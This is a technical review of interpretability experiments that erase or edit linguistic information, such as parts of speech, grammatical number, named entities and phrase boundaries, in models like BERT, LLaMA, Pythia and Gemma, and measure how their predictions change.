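The BERT experiments deleted a property at one layer at a time. Later layers can recover a property that was deleted early, and deleting it at the last layer doesn't change how earlier layers used it. *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which deletes the property at every layer. INLP is too destructive for this because it deletes so many directions that applying it at several layers makes a model produce gibberish.

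Concept scrubbing applies LEACE's minimal edit at each layer in turn. The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the input to the next. Suppose the averages for nouns and verbs at layer 2 normally differ only in the first coordinate. An edit fitted to the untouched model would delete only that coordinate. If the edit at layer 1 makes the averages differ in the second coordinate too, that difference remains and a probe can still use it. Concept scrubbing avoids this by fitting and applying the edit for layer 1, passing the edited representations to layer 2, and then fitting the edit for layer 2. It repeats this up to the last layer.

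In the 2023 experiment, researchers scrubbed part-of-speech tags from two model families, Meta's LLaMA and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Both predict the next token from the ones before it. The researchers fitted the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and measured how much they hurt prediction on another 4.2 million. The texts had no hand-made labels, so an automatic tagger supplied the tags. These presumably describe tokens the model has already read, whereas the masked BERT experiment deleted the tag of the hidden word itself.

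### LLaMA and Pythia without parts of speech

The measure is bits per byte, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the actual text, divided by the number of bytes in that text. Lower scores are better. A letter or space in English usually takes one byte, so at 0.69 bits per byte, four letters and a space take 3.45 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 11. At 1.73 bits per byte, the same five characters take 8.65 bits, or about 1 in 400.

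The table includes an older method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also makes the class averages equal but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column is the score of a predictor that uses how common each token is but not the context.

| Model | No deletion | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
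| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE multiplies every model's score by at least 2.5, while random deletion hardly changes it. LLaMA 7B normally beats the frequency baseline by 2.21 bits per byte, and scrubbing reduces that lead by 1.04 bits per byte, or 47%. The reduction is 53% for the 13B model and 59% for the 30B model, so the larger LLaMA models don't rely less on the scrubbed information.

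Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models do worse than the frequency baseline. Losing word-class information can't alone explain this, because a model without it could still predict common tokens. The edits probably put later layers into states that never occurred in training and led to confident wrong predictions. The increase from 0.62 to 3.20 in Pythia 12B therefore shows that scrubbing breaks the model, but it is a poor measure of how much the model relies on parts of speech. The LLaMA results are easier to interpret because those models still benefit somewhat from context.

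SAL raises the scores 1.2 to 2.5 times as much as LEACE. *LEACE* concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. LEACE could overestimate it too, since even its small edits can damage other information. As in the BERT experiments, the random control doesn't match the size of those edits, and here any mismatch builds up across the layers.

### Grammatical number in verb agreement

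Average word-prediction scores cover both words that grammar determines and words it hardly affects. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) instead chose a task that a model can't solve without the property they removed. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", the verb has to be "goes" because "boy" is singular, even though the plural "keys" is closer. BERT passes if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The test sentences came from Wikipedia.

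They used INLP to remove grammatical number from either the subject or the masked verb, in one layer at a time. The table shows how far BERT's accuracy fell.

| Layer | Number removed from subject (points) | Number removed from masked verb (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 5 | 29 | 0 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

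Each deletion removed between 13 and 70 directions. Deleting the same number of random directions at these layers never reduced performance by more than one point, so deletion in general doesn't explain the damage.

The two columns show BERT moving information about number from the subject to the verb. By layer 9, the verb's position contains the necessary information, and deleting number from the subject no longer matters. Before layer 9, deleting number from the verb's position does little harm, because later layers can still get it from the rest of the sentence.

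Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a layer move information from one token to another. When they stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points, and when they stopped every token from doing so, it fell by up to 40. Most of the information about the subject therefore reaches the verb through other words.

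BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Deleting directions learned from nouns at the verb's position had no effect, nor did deleting directions learned from verbs at the subject's position. This is a stricter control than deleting random directions, since these directions do encode number elsewhere in the sentence. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted number almost perfectly from both, and from masked verbs too. Yet deleting the directions it used had little effect at the masked verb, so even an excellent probe can find an encoding of a property that the model doesn't use.

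### Verb agreement in newer models

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested agreement in six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). The others were two larger versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2. Without training a probe, the method searches for directions along which the representations vary a lot and to which the model's choice of verb is sensitive. The measure of that choice is the total score of "are" and "were" minus the total score of "is" and "was".

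Removing a single direction made agreement worse in each model, and reversing it made the models prefer the wrong form of the verb. Reversing it while the models wrote freely inverted grammatical number throughout the text. Some damage was expected, because the method selects directions by their influence on the verb. It is more informative that a single direction controls the choice of verb form. INLP deleted 26 directions from the masked verb at BERT's layer 11, many of which may have been unnecessary.

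*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information between positions. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the neurons that follow promote or suppress singular and plural forms.

### Switching syntactic features on and off

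Recent work often edits features from a sparse autoencoder instead of directions from a probe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a representation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the subject of a clause. Researchers can set a feature's strength to zero or to a high value and see how the model's output changes. For instance, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a feature in Pythia-70m that marks plural nouns for people and animals and partly controls the form of the verb that follows.

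In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used such features to study sentences whose structure readers easily misread. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a comma. The sentence could also continue with "was", which would make "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Pythia-70m gave the comma a higher probability than "was".

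They then switched off the features for objects at "bill" and set those for subjects to a high value. They also moved the signal for the end of a clause from "bill" to "signed". After these edits, Pythia gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop. In sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where "was" had been more probable than a full stop, the opposite edits made the full stop more probable. Editing the same number of random features changed nothing. The results held on a larger set of 15,900 sentences.

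The edits also reversed the preferences of Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, but one of these reversals means little. In the "guitarist" sentences, the probability of a full stop rose only to 0.4%, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion, so Gemma probably predicted some other word.

These experiments show that the models respond to syntactic features when choosing the next word. They don't measure how much the models normally depend on those features, because the researchers raised some features and removed others at the same time. Most of the influential features detected a particular word, such as "the", rather than syntax, and some of those words should favor neither reading.

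Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, tested switching features off and strengthening them separately in Llama-3.1-8B. Their one syntactic case was linking verbs, such as "be" and "seem", which connect a subject to a description of it. GPT-4o judged whether linking verbs had become more or less prominent in Llama's output. Strengthening the features for linking verbs made the verbs more prominent in 52% of trials, compared with 24% for random features. Switching those features off made the verbs less prominent in 48% of trials, compared with 40% for random features. With 50 trials per condition, this 8-point gap could easily be chance.

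Jing and colleagues suggest that other features make up for a missing one. If so, switching off one feature at a time will tend to underestimate how much a model depends on the information it encodes.

### Question answering

A model that depends on syntax to predict the next word doesn't necessarily depend on it to answer questions about the same sentence. Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma complete versions of their sentences and asked yes-or-no questions to test whether it had understood them. It answered 83.3% correctly for the "guitarist" type and 70.9% for the "politician" type.

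Switching off the features that had influenced the next word in each type of sentence changed these scores by at most 2 points. Switching off features found with a third type of sentence had the largest effects, raising the 70.9% score to 79.2% or lowering it to 60.4%. With 48 questions per type, that is a difference of four or five answers. Many of the features that mattered for the questions just made "yes" or "no" more likely.

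This is only weak evidence that Gemma answers without using syntax. The features accounted for 7% of its next-word preference in the "guitarist" sentences and 23% in the "politician" ones, so the search missed most of the mechanism. Gemma could be using other syntactic features.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, give another reason why an edit can fail. A model may encode the same information twice, and a probe can learn to read one copy while the model uses the other. Editing the probe's copy then doesn't change the model's answer.

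They found such duplication in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. They estimated the amount of information in its representations about each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first 384 numbers in each representation contained 2.7 nats (a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms), and the other 384 contained 2.8. All 768 together also contained 2.8, but would have contained about 5.5 if the two halves held separate information.

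Tucker and colleagues therefore trained dropout probes, which receive the representation with a random part hidden at each training step, so they can't rely on a single copy of the information. They used the probes for a counterfactual intervention, which changes the encoded value of a property instead of deleting the property. They adjusted the numbers in the original representation in small steps until the probe predicted a different sentence structure.

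One set of 256 questions used sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer includes the men if "the men and the women" is read as one phrase, but not if "the women" starts a new clause. At layer 2, edits based on ordinary probes shifted the model's answers by at most 2%, while edits based on dropout probes that hid half of the input shifted them by roughly 20%. Two other kinds of ambiguity gave smaller effects.

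The dropout probes were slightly worse than the ordinary ones at reading sentence structure, so better probing doesn't explain the difference. General damage is also unlikely to explain it, because Tucker and colleagues measured the gap between edits towards one structure and edits towards the other. They also improved the model's answers to 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" by editing its representations towards the correct structure. This version of BERT seems to use syntax to answer questions, although an earlier study with ordinary probes found no sign of it.

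### Natural language inference

The same technique had almost no effect on two versions of BERT trained for natural language inference. Tucker and colleagues gave them pairs such as "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" and "The keys are green". Both models always predicted that the first sentence implied the second, and no edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1%.

The researchers then tested two models on 486 sentence pairs in which shared words can mislead, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". The model with only standard training always answered that the first sentence implied the second, so it was right half the time. Editing in the correct structure didn't help, which suggests the model doesn't use syntax on these pairs. The other model had also been trained on similar pairs and already scored 99%, so adding the correct structure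 could hardly have improved its score. An edit towards the wrong structure would have been a better test of whether it relied on syntax.

The inference task that Rozanova and colleagues used depends on two properties, the relation between two noun phrases and the context around them, which are matters of meaning more than syntax. Two of their models, both based on BERT's successor RoBERTa, did the task well, with about 80% accuracy. Removing both properties hardly affected one of these models and lowered the other's accuracy by only 1.67 points. Removing just one property changed neither model's accuracy by more than 0.11 points.

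Mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found, gave a different result. Adding these directions back raised accuracy much faster than adding random ones for the relation between the noun phrases, and for both properties together. For the context property alone, accuracy rose only slightly faster than with random directions. The models therefore probably use the relation between the noun phrases, and the deletion experiment failed to detect it. Duplicates of the information, like those in the question-answering model, would explain the failure.

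## How much do models depend on named-entity information?

BERT depends moderately on named-entity information to predict words. Deleting this information from the last layer lowered accuracy by 10.9 points when the word was visible and 9.3 points when it was hidden. These drops were 9.4 and 8.5 points larger than those from random deletion. The figures are averages over all tokens, most of which aren't part of a name, and the labels don't record which person or place a name refers to. Experiments on other models suggest that the type of a name helps with some tasks, while knowing the particular entity matters mainly for recalling facts about it.

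### Most tokens are not part of a name

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) lists the 18 entity types in OntoNotes. Eleven are names in the usual sense, such as people, countries and book titles. The other seven are dates, times, percentages, money, measurements, cardinal numbers and ordinal numbers. The entity information that Elazar and colleagues removed therefore includes whether "two" is a number as well as whether "Lisbon" is a place. An additional label, "none", covers 86.09% of tokens.

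This is why the probe, with the word visible, gains only 7.44 points over guessing. But no probe could gain more than 13.91 points, so this one avoids just over half of the errors that guessing would make. With the word hidden, it avoids a third of them. The probe for coarse part-of-speech tags, with the word visible, avoids 89% of the errors that guessing would make on that task.

The imbalance also affects how completely INLP deletes the information, because it stopped once a new probe scored within one point of the majority share. One point is less than 2% of the original probe's advantage over guessing for coarse tags with the word visible, but for named entities it is 13% with the word visible and 22% with it hidden.

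Accuracy can also miss named-entity information. Suppose a vector raises the chance that a token is a place from 2% to 40%. The probe's best answer may still be "none", in which case accuracy wouldn't reflect the change. INLP may therefore have left a good deal of named-entity information behind, which would make the measured effect too small. But it also deleted far more directions than LEACE would, which could make the effect too large. We can't tell which error is bigger without re-running the experiment with a more precise method.

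### Which words lose accuracy?

The effect on names could be much larger than the average over all tokens. If the whole excess effect with the word visible fell on tokens with an entity label, BERT's accuracy on those tokens would have dropped by 68 points, compared with about 9 points everywhere if it were spread evenly. Elazar and colleagues published no breakdown by token that would show how the effect was distributed. They repeated their one-class-at-a-time deletions for properties other than part of speech, but report only "similar trends", without figures.

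Names probably don't account for the whole effect when the word is hidden. For them to do so, BERT would need to guess at least 61% of hidden entity tokens correctly before the targeted deletion. It guessed 57.71% of all hidden tokens in this collection, and only 43% of nouns and 40% of numerals in the newspaper text. The deletion probably lowered accuracy on ordinary words too, perhaps because it also removes the signal that a token is *not* part of a name. After the deletion, BERT might no longer rule out a surname in "Maria lost the old ___ in Lisbon".

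The results for earlier layers support the same conclusion. With the word visible, deletion lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 31.09 points more than the random control. Only about 14% of tokens have an entity label, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by only about 14 points. More than half of the loss at layer 11 must therefore come from ordinary words. BERT may depend on information that these words aren't names, or that their neighbours are, but INLP may also have deleted unrelated information.

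Elazar and colleagues note that this late peak fits Tenney and colleagues' pipeline account, in which the last layers matter most for named entities. But coarse part-of-speech tags also had their largest effect at layer 11, so the peak may reflect something about that layer rather than about named entities.

When the word was hidden, the largest loss came at layer 4. Deletions in the lower layers also made the labels harder to recover with probes on later layers, as with coarse part-of-speech tags. Both peaks come from INLP, so they are as rough as the part-of-speech comparisons that used it.

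### Was the original result unclear?

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues left named entities out of their 2025 re-run partly because they thought INLP had given no clear result for them. The original figures don't support this, since named entities meet all four conditions the group set for showing that a model uses a property. In both settings, a probe beats guessing, accuracy falls much further than after random deletion, and returning the labels raises accuracy above its original level.

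Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also say that unbalanced classes are a problem for INLP and that mean projection deals with them. Mean projection gives a rare type its own direction even if recognising that type would hardly improve a probe's accuracy. Named entities are therefore one of the properties for which a re-run would be most useful. The rare types might still cause trouble, since a sample of 100,000 tokens would contain only about 14,000 entity tokens, divided among 18 types.

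### The type of a name

A model that processes the word "Lisbon" could use the fact that it is a name, that it names a place, or that it names that particular city. The BERT experiment deleted the first two kinds of information together and did not target the identity of the city.

In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of context, entity names and entity types on relation extraction, the task of identifying how two entities in a sentence are related, as in "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk". They trained BERT on several versions of a dataset with 106,264 examples and 42 relations. One version replaced each entity with a marker showing only whether it was the subject or object, and another replaced each entity with its type. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with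 the share of real relations that the model finds, and has a maximum of 1.

| Input | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Sentence with bare markers | 0.570 |
| Sentence with entity types | 0.686 |
| Sentence with full names | 0.683 |
| Entity types without the sentence | 0.277 |
| Full names without the sentence | 0.466 |

Adding entity types to the sentence improved the score by 0.116, and giving the full names instead brought no further gain. Names sometimes misled the model. For example, "Washington" appeared in the training data only as a state where someone lived, and BERT chose that relation for a sentence about someone born there. When the model was not given the sentence, names helped far more than types, which suggests it had learned which names tend to go with which relations.

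These results show that entity types are useful for relation extraction, where the relation often determines the types. For example, only a person can have a state of birth. Peng and colleagues changed the input and trained a new model for each version, so their results don't show that BERT relies on types to predict words.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested word prediction in GPT-2, a next-word model about the size of BERT-base. They removed attention heads instead of directions in the representations. For each property, they searched for the 96 of GPT-2's 144 heads most useful for predicting it, removed them, and measured the model's loss on Wikipedia text. The entity task was to name the type of a phrase already known to be an entity. It had no "none" label, so always giving the most common answer scored only 15.91%.

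Removing the entity heads raised the loss by 4.22, compared with 3.52 for 96 random heads. The excess of 0.70 means the typical probability of the correct word was half what it was after random removal. The excess was 0.27 for part of speech and between 0.10 and 0.45 for the other three properties. Named entities therefore had the largest effect, whereas in BERT they ranked behind both kinds of part-of-speech tag. Li and colleagues removed the same number of heads each time, which makes their comparison between properties fairer than the original BERT comparison.

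Removing attention heads is still a crude intervention. Removing two-thirds of them at random caused over 80% as much damage as the targeted removal, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a head that helps to identify entity types may also serve other purposes. After the targeted removal, GPT-2 named only 4.50% of the types correctly. A model that had lost only its information about types could still have scored 15.91% by always giving the most common one, so the removal damaged more than that information.

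Newer models also encode much finer entity types. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tried to change an entity's class, for example from baseball player to soccer player. At every layer, they subtracted a direction for the old class from the entity's representation and added one for the new class. They counted the edit as successful if the model then gave the new class a higher probability than the old one. The table shows their results for people.

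| Model | Class read correctly (%) | Edit succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 64 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 85 | 25 |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded in 0.14% of cases across all five kinds of entity tested, compared with 56% for the learned directions. The Llama models therefore seem to use these directions when they have to state an entity's class. The low figure for Qwen3 14B could mean that it uses the information less, or that it uses a different encoding from the one the method found. Stating a class is also a narrower task than predicting ordinary text, where the class may not matter.

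### Which entity a name refers to

"LeBron James" and "Wilson Brown" have the same OntoNotes label, but only the first is a famous basketball player. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish entities a model can recall facts about from those it can't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched sparse autoencoders for features that were active on one group and not the other, and kept those that best separated the groups across all four entity types.

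Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse to answer about a well-known player. The added vector was about twice as long as the representation itself, so this shows more about what the feature can do than about what it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence by changing the model's weights so that no layer could write in the feature's direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The model therefore seems to use this signal when deciding whether to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

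The signal also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced that attention. But the features respond to familiarity across entity types and don't distinguish a person from a city, so we can't tell from these experiments whether Gemma depends on entity types.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that were each tied to one entity. For each of 200 well-known entities, they chose the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to its name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying the output of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump was still 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons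 were similarly selective. The evidence was weaker in six other models.

Reversing and tripling a signal is a stronger intervention than deleting it, so these figures probably overstate how much the model relies on one neuron. Some of the neurons may respond to a word instead of an entity. For example, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy.

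Before training, Cohen and colleagues replaced names in the text with placeholders such as PERSON184, which keep the type of entity and stay the same when a name recurs within a document. They left dates and numbers unchanged and missed about 13% of names. They then compared models trained on this text with matching models trained on the original. The table shows the accuracy of one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models on two sets of factual questions, LAMA and SQuAD.

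| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Names replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 34.7 | 3.9 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, with a supporting text | 43.2 | 48.5 |
| SQuAD, with a supporting text | 55.9 | 59.8 |

Scores from memory collapse partly because the names in the questions were replaced too, and a model can't say where PERSON184 was born without a text to consult. However, Cohen and colleagues report the same average of 2.9% when they left the names in the questions, so the model had learned few facts about the named entities.

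With a supporting text, the model did slightly better without real names, so a model can learn to read well without knowing who or what the names refer to. An ordinary model may still use that knowledge when it reads, since the new model may have learned a different approach by training on placeholders. We also can't infer much from this experiment about the labels deleted from BERT, because every placeholder still marks its token as a name and gives its type.

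## When do phrase boundaries matter?

Probes can read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer with about 85% accuracy, yet deleting this information there hardly changes which words BERT predicts. This is most likely because BERT uses the information in its middle layers and barely depends on it by the last one. Other experiments have found much larger effects of phrase-level information. Changing it can make BERT choose the wrong form of a verb, and removing it stops small translation and parsing models from handling unfamiliar sentence structures. Removing related information about idioms makes translation models translate some of them word for word.

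### Phrase boundaries in BERT's middle layers

Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT handles phrase boundaries before its last layer. Their results from deleting this information one layer at a time partly support this. When the word BERT had to predict was hidden, deleting information about phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and deleting information about phrase ends did the most at layer 6. However, Elazar and colleagues describe the loss for phrase starts as small.

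The support is weaker than it looks because the researchers proposed the explanation for visible words. In that setting, they don't identify any layer where phrase boundaries matter, and they report that deleting each property they tested improved word prediction at some layers.

They also tested whether probes could recover the boundaries from later layers. With the word hidden, phrase ends were harder to recover after deletions in the lower and upper layers than after deletions in the middle. So the deletion that hurt word prediction most was one that BERT could partly undo. Perhaps BERT uses phrase ends just after layer 6, before it has rebuilt them.

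These layer results come from INLP, so they are as rough as the ones for parts of speech. Re-testing phrase boundaries with LEACE would be more likely to find an effect at layers 5 to 7 than at the last layer. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues expected little from a re-test, but they based that on the last layer.

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of work on BERT, also describes wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. For example, one group reconstructed the depth of words in a sentence's grammatical tree most successfully from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base. The evidence on simple, unnested phrases is less consistent, and some of it favours the lower layers. All of these findings concern the information that probes can extract from each layer.

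In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence instead of using probes. They then put the resulting vectors back in the original word order and measured how far the vectors had moved. In "Maria lost the old maps in Lisbon", swapping "old" and "maps" stays within a phrase, while swapping "maps" and "in" crosses a phrase boundary.

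Swapping two words across a phrase boundary moved BERT's vectors further than swapping two words within a phrase. The more nested boundaries lay between the two words, the further the vectors moved, and this relationship grew stronger in later layers. In another test, swapping two whole phrases moved the vectors less than swapping two strings of the same length that weren't phrases, and this was true even for words that had stayed in place.

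BERT's vectors therefore depend on phrase structure, although a swap across a phrase boundary may also just produce a stranger sequence of words. Alleman and colleagues measured the vectors and not the predictions, so these differences might not affect which word BERT predicts.

### Moving a verb into a relative clause

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on sentences where the correct verb depends on a clause boundary. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", "the officers love" is a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun. The missing verb is outside this clause, so it must agree with "skater", and the correct word is "is". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it might match the verb to "officers" and predict "are".

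Their method, AlterRep, is a counterfactual intervention, like the edits Tucker and colleagues made to sentence structure. They used INLP to find directions that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside one, and kept eight, which span a subspace of BERT's 768 dimensions. Using more directions captures more information about relative clauses, but also more that has little to do with them. The results were similar with other numbers of directions.

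The training sentences made it hard for the probes to rely on anything else. "Book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so a probe can't succeed by recognising the word. All the verbs were in the past tense, which in English rarely shows whether the subject is singular or plural. The directions were therefore unlikely to encode number, which would have directly affected the choice between "is" and "are".

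AlterRep splits a representation h into the part that INLP would keep, h_N, and its components along the eight directions wᵢ. It then produces two new versions:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ

Each wᵢ has length one and points towards "inside a relative clause". The published formula flips the sign of any component that points the wrong way, which gives the same result as the absolute values used here. All eight probes then classify h⁺ as inside a relative clause and h⁻ as outside one, however they classified the original. Ravfogel and colleagues set α, the strength of the edit, to 4.

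With a single direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component along w is 2 and h_N is (0.8, −0.6). Amnesic probing would stop there. AlterRep instead gives:

h⁺ = (0.8, −0.6) + 4 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 5.8)

h⁻ = (0.8, −0.6) − 4 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−4.0, −7.0)

The researchers edited the vector of the masked verb at one layer of BERT, then ran the remaining layers. They measured the probability of error, which is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the combined probability of "is" and "are". They tested five types of relative clause, with 1,750 sentences of each.

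In BERT-base, only edits at layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effects. When the noun in the clause differed in number from the subject, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of error by up to 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Encoding it as outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, which was within the margin of error. The probability of error was only 8% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. On the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and made BERT prefer the right form in up to 30% of cases.

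The controls suggest that the edits changed how BERT encodes the clause boundary rather than how it handles agreement in general. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits in ten random subspaces of the same size didn't produce the predicted pattern either. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of the boundary is partly shared across types.

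Probes detected relative clauses with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embeddings, so high probe accuracy at a layer again didn't show that BERT used the information there. The lack of an effect outside the middle layers is less certain than the effect within them, because later layers process the vectors nonlinearly and BERT may use an encoding that linear probes don't find.

The 14-point rise also doesn't measure how much BERT normally relies on the boundary, because α = 4 makes the edited signal four times as strong as the original, whereas deletion would reduce it to zero. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other values of α. But at α = 8, errors also rose somewhat in sentences where the boundary should make no difference, which suggests that the edit caused more general damage.

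When the experiment was repeated in BERT-large, the edits had an effect at layers 12 to 17 of 24. In three smaller versions of BERT, encoding the verb as inside the clause raised errors more than random edits did at one or two layers near the middle. The smallest version, which has only two layers, showed no effect of this kind.

The timing in BERT-base fits well with Lasri and colleagues' finding that the verb's position has the number it needs by layer 9. BERT seems to use the clause boundary while the verb's position is still collecting a number from one of the nouns, and changing the boundary after that is too late to affect the number. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) reports something comparable in Google's Gemma, a next-word model, where information about the subject reaches the word "that" and the verb after it in the middle layers.

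### Phrase boundaries in translation and parsing

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) removed the same kind of phrase boundaries that Elazar and colleagues had removed from BERT, but from small transformers with different tasks. They trained these models from scratch on 80,000 generated English sentences. Some models learned to translate the sentences into Japanese, and others learned semantic parsing, the conversion of a sentence into a logical formula that expresses its meaning.

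Two tests checked whether the models could handle familiar phrases in new positions. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In one test, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat"), and in the other, subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup"). An answer counted as correct only if every token matched.

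The models were almost perfect on familiar structures but much worse on new ones. Kumon and Yanaka then searched each model for a subnetwork, a part of the network that does better when the rest of the weights are switched off. They used some of the new sentences to find the subnetworks and others to test them.

| Task | New position | Whole model (%) | Subnetwork (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
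| Translation | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

They next applied concept scrubbing, which uses LEACE at every layer in turn. Removing phrase boundaries (the starts and ends of phrases) reduced the accuracy of all four subnetworks to almost zero. In a separate experiment, removing dependency labels did the same in semantic parsing, but the translation subnetworks kept some of their accuracy.

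To check for general damage, they tested whether a linear classifier could still translate the content words one by one from the last layer of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the English sentence. This task doesn't require syntax. The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the classifier translated every content word correctly.

| Network | Before removal (%) | Without phrase boundaries (%) | Without dependency labels (%) |
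|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 90.1 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Indirect-object subnetwork | 87.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| Subject subnetwork | 88.0 | 81.2 | 88.2 |

Removing dependency labels made almost no difference to word-by-word translation, and removing phrase boundaries lowered the score by at most 7 points. The encoder therefore kept most of its information about the words themselves. The check didn't cover the decoder, the half of the model that generates the output, so scrubbing could have done other damage there.

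The scoring also makes the collapse look larger than a similar loss would in BERT. If a model has a 60% chance of getting each of ten tokens right, independently, it gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time. A model can therefore score near zero on whole sentences while getting many words right. Even so, these models clearly needed phrase boundaries to produce complete answers, while deleting the boundaries from BERT's last layer made it get at most about one more word in a hundred wrong.

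When Kumon and Yanaka removed only the boundaries involved in describing indirect objects, the indirect-object subnetworks got worse but still solved many of the sentences. They conclude that these subnetworks also use some method that doesn't depend on sentence structure. For subjects, however, removing the corresponding boundaries did almost as much damage as removing all phrase boundaries.

In the subject test, removing the boundaries involved in describing *direct* objects improved accuracy considerably, especially in semantic parsing. The models had learned from training that such phrases belong with direct objects, which apparently lowered their accuracy in this test. So a model can depend on phrase information and make mistakes because of it.

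It is less clear which task depends more on syntax. Kumon and Yanaka report that accuracy fell less in semantic parsing than in translation, but they conclude that the parsing models relied on syntax more. A smaller drop would normally suggest the opposite. However, only the translation subnetworks still worked after dependency labels were removed, which suggests that translation is possible to some extent without them. The models were also very small and trained on artificial sentences, so the results may not apply to larger models trained on ordinary text.

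### Making idioms literal

Phrase boundaries don't show whether a phrase is an idiom. "Kick the bucket" has the same structure whether it means dying or kicking a container. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, studied how seven models that translate from English into other European languages handle this difference.

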